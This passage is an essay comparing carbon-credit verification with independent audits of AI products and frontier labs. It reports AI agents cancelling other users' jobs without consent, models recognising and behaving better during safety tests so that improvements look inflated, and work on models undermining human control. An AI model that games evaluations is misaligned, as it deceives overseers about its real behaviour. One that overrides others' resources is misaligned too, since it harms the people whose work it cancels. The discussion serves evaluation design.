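An AI product can also serve its own user well at other people's expense. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people's AI agents need the same limited resource. They ran five models through 77 simulated scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software releases, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In each setting they compared a single agent working for everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each person had their own agent. Only some teams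 could exchange messages.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In the computing budget setting, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams running the same model achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator's final order honoured one person's specific request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as the orders from teams that could message each other.

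The clinic test most closely resembles leakage. The calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving somebody with a routine appointment. The researchers counted a success only if the urgent patient was booked in time and the displaced patient got another slot. When facts about each patient arrived over several calls, teams running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%. A company that sells booking assistants and counts only its own customers' appointments would miss anyone who lost a slot and never got another.

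Much of the failure came from poor coordination rather than selfishness. As teams in the computing test grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents interfered with each other more directly, stopping or cutting back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without interference, so an auditor who looked only at the group's result would have missed the people whose work was cancelled.

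The study compares one way of using AI with another, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off without agents. Paliskara and colleagues also built the scenarios to create conflict, and simple changes helped a lot. When they told agents in the clinic to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

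Agents can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same information and tended to choose the same resource. Groups running a model called Sol finished an average of 6.0 of the eight available jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, which helped the agents spread out, and fell to 5.1 when all nine got the same number. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem, because its choice was bad only when the others made it too.

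### Where to draw the boundary

Holdout groups can make displacement more misleading for an auditor. Suppose 1,000 shops each lose 10 payments a year to fraud, and a vendor installs an AI fraud detector in a random half of them. The detector doesn't reduce total fraud, but it leads fraudsters to move two frauds a year from each protected shop to an unprotected one. The protected shops now have 8 frauds each and the holdout shops have 12, so the vendor can report a 33% reduction from a randomised trial although the total has not changed. The comparison counts each displaced fraud twice, once as a decrease in the protected shops and again as an increase in the holdout shops used as the baseline.

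To detect fraud that moves from one shop to another, an auditor can randomise whole towns instead of shops and count fraud at every shop in each town, including those without the detector. This works as long as most fraudsters stay in one town. If they operate nationally, the auditor may have to compare countries or periods, which gives weaker evidence.

The auditor should generally set the audit's boundary to include the people and places the harm could move to, which usually makes it wider than the product.

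| How harm could move | What to count | Where the data might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch products | Harm to the same users on any product | Surveys of users the product refused, browsing panels |
| Offenders switch targets | Harm to similar targets without the product | Police, bank and insurance records |
| Users take more risks | Harm during the whole activity, not only while the product is active | Accident records, spot checks |
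| Users' gains cost others | Outcomes for everyone who shares the resource | Records from the clinic, platform or employer |

An auditor can't follow every possible effect, and no vendor could pass an audit without a boundary. To decide where to stop, the auditor can calculate how much displacement would cancel the benefit. The chatbot in the earlier example loses its whole benefit if 40% of the refused users switch. Under the age-verification laws, four-fifths of the affected browsing moved elsewhere, so 40% is plausible and the auditor should investigate. If the alternative chatbot were only half as harmful as the original, half the benefit would remain even if every refused user switched, and the auditor could reasonably work on something else.

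The vendor will often have no data beyond its own product. A chatbot company can see that a user left, but not where they went. It could survey a sample of those users, or pay for the kind of browsing data that researchers used to study the age-verification laws. Privacy may rule out some of this, particularly for users in crisis. Verra applies a cautious default when data is missing. An AI auditor could do the same, but its default for chatbots would be mostly guesswork for now, whereas Verra could draw on estimates of supply and demand for many crops.

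The vendor can say that its chatbot gives fewer harmful replies, because its own records can show this. It should not say that fewer people come to harm unless it has outside data on what happens to users who leave.

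## Who checks the claim, and who pays the checker?

Each test described so far depends on judgements, such as which fields make a fair comparison or how far away to look for harm that has moved. The seller usually makes these judgements first and gains from making them generously, so somebody else has to check them. In carbon markets, the developer chooses and pays the checker. AI companies also choose their checkers, though some checkers refuse payment.

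### How a developer hires its verifier

A registry publishes a list of approved auditors. The developer picks one, negotiates a fee, and hires it to validate the project plan and later to verify each claim for credits. The largest auditing firms include SGS, DNV and Bureau Veritas, according to the environmental news site Mongabay.

The registry, Verra, says its staff review every audit before it certifies a project or issues credits, and that they often find problems. The auditor must address these, and Verra refuses the credits or changes how many it issues. Auditors also need outside accreditation, and since 2024 Verra has scored their work and can suspend those that do badly.

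The developer has far more money at stake in the audit than the auditor does. Suppose a developer claims 100,000 credits worth $20 each and pays $40,000 for the audit. If the auditor cuts the claim by 40%, the developer loses $800,000, twenty times the audit fee, and the auditor may not get next year's contract.

Verra's fees also rise with the number of credits a developer claims. A registry has a reputation to protect, since the market for voluntary offsets shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2024 amid doubts about quality. But it collects its fees before a scandal would hurt it, and other registries would bear some of the losses.

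### Ninety-five projects that overstated their credits

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, think this structure makes unbiased audits impossible. For *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025), they collected 95 Verra projects that the registry or earlier research had identified as seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or handed out cleaner cookstoves, and none was a soil carbon project.

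The two researchers found 305 audits of the projects, and 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors had done at least one, according to replies to their critics that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) explains that the 33 were the auditors still active in December 2024. If one or two careless firms had approved all the bad projects, Verra could have solved the problem by dropping them. Coglianese and Giles argue that a problem spread over so many firms is more likely to come from the system.

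The Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved. Four auditors approved it, and all four were still auditing when Giles discussed the case on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*.

Money is only part of their explanation. People also tend to interpret evidence in favour of whoever they work for, without noticing. In laboratory experiments, auditors told to imagine they represented the seller favoured the seller, although nobody paid them to. In another experiment, financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a small board, which was meant to make them more careful, but their bias got worse. Carbon audits leave plenty of room for this bias. Giles told Mongabay she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

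### Verra's reply

Verra objects that Coglianese and Giles picked 95 of 2,485 registered projects, already knowing that those 95 had overstated their credits, and implied that the whole system had failed. The cookstove cases came from C-Quest Capital, which in 2024 disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive. Verra thinks it unfair to blame auditors for a client's alleged crimes. By Verra's own initial count, four auditors did most of the validations at issue. Verra also suspended four auditors involved in 37 rice projects and presents the suspensions as proof that its oversight works.

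Verra points out that the company seeking certification usually pays the auditor in other industries too, including financial auditing and food safety. In its view, what matters is whether somebody oversees the auditors.

Verra says that an auditor's job is to check whether a project followed the rules, not to write them. The auditors' trade association went further, saying that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning registries such as Verra. Yet Verra has also said that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". A buyer who reads both statements may reasonably wonder whether the registry or the auditor is vouching for the credits.

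Coglianese and Giles reply that they never called their sample representative, and that Verra did not dispute their main point, the conflict of interest. They say it doesn't matter whether fraud, mistakes or bad assumptions inflated the credits, because auditors approved them in every case. They also reject the comparison with other industries, arguing that carbon audits depend unusually heavily on judgement.

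### What a list of failures can show

Ninety-five failures are more than enough to refute a promise that auditors ensure credits are real, but they don't show how often audits fail, because the researchers left out the successes. A 2024 review by Benedict Probst and colleagues is better evidence of that. According to Mongabay, it covered 2,346 projects and estimated that more than 84% of their credits did not reflect real reductions.

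Even that figure doesn't show that auditors were at fault. Probst told Mongabay that fixing the audits would still leave many methodologies flawed. An unbiased auditor could have approved Australia's credits for soil carbon gains caused by rain, since the rules allowed them.

The spread across 21 auditors is weaker evidence than it seems. If 95 bad projects were assigned at random to 33 equally busy auditors, one auditor per project, about 31 auditors would have at least one, even if every auditor were unbiased and the protocols caused all the errors. Verra's count has a similar weakness, because its four auditors may simply do the most work. We would need each firm's failures as a share of its audits to tell a careless firm from a busy one.

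Verra is partly right about fraud, since an auditor not paid by the developer might have believed the same false cookstove data. The C-Quest case undermines the promise that audits guarantee credits, but it is weak evidence for changing who pays the auditor.

The developer chose and paid the auditors in all 95 projects, so the sample alone can't show whether payment biases audits. Testing that requires similar audits that somebody else paid for, which an experiment in India provided.

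### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires annual environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. An outside auditor measures each factory's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Under the old system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an alternative they tested with the regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. Each of those factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements ("back-checks") at some of the factories, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

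Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of factories under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut theirs. Once a factory could no longer count on a favourable report, it had a reason to pollute less.

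Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is much better evidence for Coglianese and Giles's argument than their own list of projects, because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the back-checks. A registry that adopted only one of them might gain much less. Also, a technician can repeat a chimney reading or a soil sample, but can't check a carbon baseline this way because nobody can measure it.

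### Proposals for carbon markets

The ratings firm Renoster proposed similar reforms for Verra in a 2024 report. The registry would assign auditors at random, pay them from a global fund and give them a bonus for catching inflated claims. The bonus is the weakest of the three ideas, because an auditor who earns more by finding errors may report errors that aren't there. Gujarat's rule was better because it rewarded accuracy, which discourages auditors both from missing real errors and from reporting false ones.

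Verra replied that random assignment would be "complicated" and that an auditor from another region could double the cost. The added cost would matter less for larger projects. If a $40,000 audit doubled in price, a project with 5,000 credits would pay another $8 per credit. For the 3.03 million credits that Boomitra received in Mexico, the increase would be about one cent per credit. Verra could also choose at random from auditors within the region.

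Transparency International U.S. also supports random assignment, and wants registries to disclose failed verifications and cases where an auditor keeps working for the same client. The disclosure rule would be cheap and would expose a developer who hired a second auditor after the first refused to approve a claim.

*Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, Brookings Institution, June 2026) recommends a second check after the results are in. A company could use a credit as an offset only if an independent evaluation had confirmed the gain. Credits that failed could still be sold as contributions to climate work, but the buyer could not subtract them from its emissions.

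Delacote and colleagues want a new research organisation to do the evaluations. They would model it on J-PAL, a network Duflo co-founded, in which more than 1,000 researchers test anti-poverty programmes. The new organisation would mostly compare projects with similar places outside them, and would run a few randomised trials to check how accurate those comparisons are. Foundations, governments, developers and buyers would fund it. Developers would therefore still provide some of the money, but they would no longer each hire their own evaluators.

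The paper also proposes requiring developers to publish their exact boundaries, their assumed baselines and the prices buyers pay. Such evaluations could have identified the soil credits issued for carbon gains that came from rain, because fields outside the projects got the same weather.

The main drawback is that farmers would wait longer for money they might never receive, so Delacote and colleagues suggest that buyers pay basic project costs up front and the rest once an evaluator confirms the result. They think giving any U.S. agency authority over the voluntary market would probably take an act of Congress.

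### Four levels of assurance for AI

AI vendors mostly have no registry to satisfy, and Evolv could advertise a test as independent after helping to design it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers should place in its findings.

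| Level | Length | What the auditor can see or do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system; read a small amount of internal information |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | See part of the inner workings of key systems; interview staff; repeat some of the company's own tests |
| 3: high | Several years | See the full inner workings of all models; investigate any area of concern |
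| 4: very high | Continuous | Understand all the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception |

The January 2026 paper calls level 1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for frontier models. It recommends that the leading companies aim for level 2 soon. When the paper came out, nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. If Verra had used a label like this to tell buyers that its audits were not designed to detect fraud, its defence in the cookstove dispute would be stronger, but buyers might have paid less for the credits.

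The levels mainly describe how deeply an auditor looks. An auditor could see every file and still go easy on a client, so Brundage and colleagues treat independence separately. They want auditors and companies to disclose their financial ties, and they want contract terms standardized so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also think people who move between the industry and an auditing firm should have to wait before they work on related audits.

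They warn of the risks when the audited company pays the auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Unlike Verra, whose fees rise with the number of credits, it would not earn more when an AI company passed.

### METR at Anthropic

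In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators got company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

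METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything not already public. That sounds broader than the narrow redactions in the October arrangement, so different terms may have applied.

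METR could at least say that redactions had been made and which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. A reader therefore knows roughly how much to take on trust, but still can't check the reasoning.

On 27 November the chair of the UK House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not share the full report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

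Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic can't work. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that accountants with similar ties could legally audit a client. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove the supervisors that regulators place inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

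Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence against the charge. The objection about access still applies, because METR can't see unreleased models unless their developers let it, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if it takes no money. The laboratory experiments on auditors suggest that unpaid evaluators may also come to share the company's view.

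### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused.

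OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential material, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A full copy goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above OpenAI's managers will read what the public can't. This is a real safeguard, but it can't replace an outside regulator because the committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI.

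Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has a team of six and four months for the pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

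OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the public hears about them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a product doesn't work as advertised, because customers keep buying it in the meantime.

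Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If a carbon developer tried to buy its verifier, people would question the verifier's independence even if it refused.

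Safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme gives far less than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Judging by length and access, Transluce's pilot looks like level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, and Apollo's looks closer to level 2.

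### Carbon verifiers and AI assessors compared

| | Carbon verifier | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer, from a registry's list | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The developer | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | The project's records | Similar to an employee's | Agreed separately with each assessor |
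| Publication | The registry gets the audit and decides on the credits | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

AI assessors that take no payment from the companies they assess are more financially independent than carbon verifiers. AI assessors can also tell the public directly what they found and what the company withheld, whereas carbon verifiers write mainly for the registry.

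A carbon developer has to hire an auditor from an approved list, while an AI company can decide not to invite any assessors. A registry can also refuse to issue credits after a bad audit, but neither AI company has given its assessors the power to stop a release.

None of these schemes has tried what worked in Gujarat, where the regulator assigned auditors at random and sent somebody else to repeat their measurements. Random assignment would be hard to apply to frontier AI companies, because few organisations have the expertise and clearance to audit them. Checking the auditors' work would be easier, because a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests without needing any additional access.

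### What the assessors study

The embedded assessors mostly study whether a model might be dangerous. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine human control. METR's report on Anthropic covered the speed of AI research. These questions are important, but schools and hospitals can't use the answers to judge whether a scanner prevents stabbings or a sepsis model saves lives.

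Even on their own subject, the assessors often have no precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science, and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A soil verifier has a protocol and a number of tonnes to check, while an assessor inside an AI company often has to decide what to measure first.

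Outsiders have so far done the best checks of claims that a product makes people safer. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined Waymo's crashes. The vendors did not hire either group. But neither vendor had to wait for the findings before selling its product, and most AI products never get such a check.

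## Where does the comparison between soil carbon and AI safety break down?

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a ploughed field in Iowa or a power station in Poland. A company in one country can therefore pay a farmer in another to store carbon and subtract that amount from its own emissions. Harms from AI products aren't interchangeable in this way, and several other features of soil schemes have no counterpart in AI. Most of these differences make an AI claim harder to audit than a soil credit, but a few make it easier.

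### Harms don't come in tonnes

Salzman and Ruhl (2001), in *Apples for Oranges*, argue that environmental markets protect the environment only if the units traded are alike in the ways that matter, and that units can differ in place, type and timing. US law, for example, lets a developer destroy a wetland if somebody restores another one elsewhere. Most of these trades are measured in acres. A marsh that protected a town from floods may be replaced by a restored one of the same size that protects almost nobody, and the acreage total won't show the loss. Some schemes require four or five restored acres for each one destroyed, but the extra acres don't protect the town from floods either.

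Carbon dioxide is one of the better cases, but even its unit is a proxy for damage to society. Nobody can calculate that damage directly, so soil protocols convert nitrous oxide and methane into carbon dioxide equivalent based on how much each gas warms the planet.

AI safety has no proxy that good. A prevented stabbing, a blocked fraud and a correct answer about an overdose have little in common. Suppose a chatbot update prevents 10,000 minor injuries a year and causes one extra death. The update does more good than harm if a death counts as 5,000 minor injuries, but more harm than good if it counts as 20,000. An auditor can count the injuries and deaths but can't determine the right weight by measurement.

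Governments do assign weights to harms when they put a dollar value on a life to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. But an AI vendor that chose its own weights would have an incentive to favour its product. An auditor should report each kind of harm separately and leave the weighing to a regulator or the customer.

### When an average gain becomes a licence

Companies use carbon credits to justify emitting. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the view that an offset emission is morally the same as no emission. On that view, an average American could go on emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt by paying $210 for offsets, or about $15 a tonne.

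Most AI safety claims only help to sell a product, whereas a carbon credit lets its buyer justify emissions. A school that buys a weapons scanner gains no permission to harm students, so even a false claim about the scanner doesn't excuse a new harm. That is a reason to demand less proof for an ordinary safety claim than for a carbon credit.

A safety claim becomes a licence when someone uses a gain in one place to justify a harm in another. Under US vehicle law, for example, a manufacturer can seek an exemption from a safety standard by showing that the standard would keep it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. In principle, the exempted car could be worse in the respect the standard covers if its other safety features made up for it.

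In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that regulators were also clearing the way for robotaxis without brake pedals. The law also allows exemptions for other reasons, such as making it easier to test a new safety feature on the road, so the Zoox decision alone does not show that regulators accepted an average gain as an excuse.

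In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity consider when this kind of trade is defensible. They imagine people whose motorboats poison a river that others drink from downstream. Meg runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds, so nobody's risk changes. Greg boats just as much but runs his machine in a different river. His choice makes people on the first river more likely to fall ill and people on the second less likely, and Barry and Cullity see no clear way for him to justify this to the first group.

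They think carbon offsetting can be like Meg's boating. Nobody can predict whom a particular tonne of carbon dioxide will harm, so someone who emits a tonne and has another removed at the right time leaves everyone's chance of being harmed unchanged. They apply the argument only to offsets that take carbon out of the air, not to those that pay someone else not to emit. Soil credits can be either kind, and the protocols CarbonPlan reviewed did not track the two separately, so a buyer may not know whether the argument applies.

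*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, rejects the defence of offsetting even when the offsets remove carbon. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, emitting in one place and removing carbon in another changes which storms form and whom they hit, so the people harmed are mostly not the people helped. John and colleagues compare the buyer of offsets to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety abroad that saves at least as many lives. Barry and Cullity instead compare the buyer to someone who shakes a bag of lottery balls before the draw, which may change who loses but gives nobody worse odds.

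An AI auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because many AI trades would fail even Barry and Cullity's more lenient test. The vendor can often tell in advance which group will gain and which will lose. Suppose a robotaxi prevents 900 injuries a year among people in cars and causes 100 extra injuries among cyclists. Total injuries fall by 800, but the cyclists are in the same position as the people on Greg's first river. If the risk had fallen for cyclists too, the company could fairly cite the average in its defense, even though some people would still die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

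The same test applies when a vendor uses an average gain to excuse a rare, severe harm. A chatbot might give most users slightly better health advice but give one user in ten million a fatal answer. If every user faces the same odds, each may still be better off, depending on how much weight a small chance of death deserves. If nearly all the fatal answers go to teenagers in crisis, better advice for adults doesn't excuse them. The vendor can't defend itself by failing to check who is harmed, because Barry and Cullity judge risk by the evidence a person could reasonably be expected to know. An auditor should therefore check the gain separately for each group that could plausibly lose, which takes more data because each group is smaller than the whole.

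Pollution trading has produced a real case of this. Under Rule 1610, which Salzman and Ruhl describe, refineries could release more organic fumes in exchange for cuts in fumes from vehicles. Vehicle fumes spread across a region, while a refinery's fumes collect around its neighbours and may be more likely to cause cancer. Total emissions could stay the same while the refinery's neighbours became less safe.

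Delay also matters more for AI than for carbon offsets. Carbon dioxide does its damage over more than 1,000 years, so an offset that takes effect a year late still prevents nearly all of it. Barry and Cullity cite an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If offsets lag by a year, they put the loss at four hours. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can hurt somebody the same day, so a vendor's promise to add a safeguard next year doesn't protect people who use the chatbot before then.

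### Models that recognise a test

A field contains the same amount of carbon whether or not somebody samples it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included remarks by the model about being tested. Anthropic concluded that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

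OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people should assume future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, since one increase between models doesn't show where the trend will end.

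A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, which could greatly inflate a claimed improvement. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply in 1% of real conversations but never do so when they recognise a test. The old model recognises a fifth of the tests, so it fails 0.8% of them. The new one recognises four-fifths and fails 0.2%. The vendor can then report a 75% drop in failures, even though the rate of harmful replies in real conversations is still 1%.

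Sampling error in soil shrinks as the developer takes more samples, but this error would be the same after a million test conversations as after a thousand. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Soil samplers who suspect a farmer of spreading compost on known sampling spots can choose new ones. An AI auditor can likewise examine a random sample of real conversations, with protections for users' privacy, instead of writing artificial ones. Engineers uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by measuring the exhaust from its diesel cars on ordinary roads. The cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

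This problem affects claims about real-world outcomes less. Waymo's crash figures come from carrying passengers in real cities, so there is no separate test for the software to detect. The risk is greatest for claims about how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because vendors usually support them with results from artificial prompts.

### Experiments that take weeks

Experiments are much faster and cheaper in AI than in soil carbon. A soil carbon developer may wait five years for a difference large enough to detect. An auditor can ask two versions of a chatbot the same question in a minute, and a vendor can often get results from a holdout group within weeks.

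AI vendors with many users can run a large enough trial quickly. Suppose one user in 1,000 reports a certain harm each week, and a new safeguard reduces this by a tenth. The vendor needs about 1.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the same kind of calculation that gave 3.5 million students for the weapons scanner. A popular chatbot has that many users on any afternoon, so the trial could finish in a week. The vendor could repeat it for the next version, whereas a soil developer who doubts a result has to wait several more growing seasons.

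This advantage has limits. An experiment lasting weeks can't measure a harm that builds up over years, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. A company that sells scanners to schools needs much longer to run an experiment, because it has to install equipment and wait for rare events. And only the vendor can decide who gets the software, so outsiders benefit only if the vendor agrees to randomise access and publishes the result.

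Auditors should be less willing to accept a modelled baseline when a trial is easy to run. A soil developer can argue that a better baseline would take years and cost too much, but a chatbot company usually can't say that about a common harm it can observe within its own product.

### Who suffers if the certificate is false

A company that buys a false carbon credit still gets a registry entry to set against its emissions, and the rest of the world bears the extra warming. Unless somebody exposes the credit, the company does better with a cheap false one than an expensive real one. The seller gains too, so neither side has much reason to check the credit closely. Salzman and Ruhl warn of a similar bias in other environmental markets, among both traders and the agencies that approve their trades. They want agencies to do more checking after a trade, when they can see its results.

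AI buyers often have more reason than carbon credit buyers to want an honest audit. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is the one harmed if the answer is wrong. A vendor with a good product could attract such customers by paying for an honest audit.

But a user who wants to know whether an AI product is safe may have no way to find out. If a product injures one user in 10,000, nearly all the others will have good experiences and recommend it to their friends. Users can put pressure on a vendor only if somebody collects and publishes reports of the injuries.

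The incentive also fails when the buyer is not the person at risk. A scanner bought by a school board can miss a knife that is then used on a student, and a robotaxi chosen by a passenger can hit a cyclist. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that the effects of advanced AI models fall largely on people with "little ability to scrutinize or contest" them.

The school board presumably cares about its students, but after a stabbing it also has to show parents that it did something, and installing a scanner at the door does that whether or not the scanner works. In that respect the board is like a company that needs a credit for its annual report. Before deciding how much evidence to require, an auditor should ask who gets hurt if the claim is false and whether those people chose the product.

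### Permits for computing power

The best-developed published comparison between carbon markets and AI safety uses emissions permits rather than soil carbon credits. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the computing power used to train powerful models. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The EU caps total emissions from the companies it covers, and each company must hold enough permits for what it emits. Christoph reports that emissions under the system have fallen by about 47%.

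Under the proposal, a regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits for it. Independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier for each developer. For a run that uses 10 million chip-hours, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 8 million permits, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.2 would need 12 million. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

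The proposal relies on computing power being easy to count. Cloud companies already meter and bill for it, so an auditor can compare a developer's declaration with the invoices. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists detectability and quantifiability among the reasons governments can regulate computing power.

To check a permit, an auditor has to establish how much computing power the developer used, whereas checking an offset means estimating how much harm would have occurred without a project, which cannot be measured. A developer that hides half of its computing power breaks the cap, but its competitors have a reason to report it because they paid for their own permits. Every false offset also allows more harm than the cap was meant to allow, but both the buyer and the seller gain from it.

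Christoph lists "questionable offsets" among the carbon market's failings. A permit system for computing power could avoid most of that problem by excluding offsets.

However, the risk multiplier depends on safety tests, so the problems with testing remain. If a model recognises the tests and receives a multiplier of 0.8 when it should have been 1.2, the developer avoids a third of its obligation. Christoph also concedes that "Compute is not harm" and that developers could split a large run into smaller ones to stay below a threshold. *LLM Harms* (2025) adds that a regulator would find it hard to enforce such limits worldwide or to tell beneficial projects from harmful ones.

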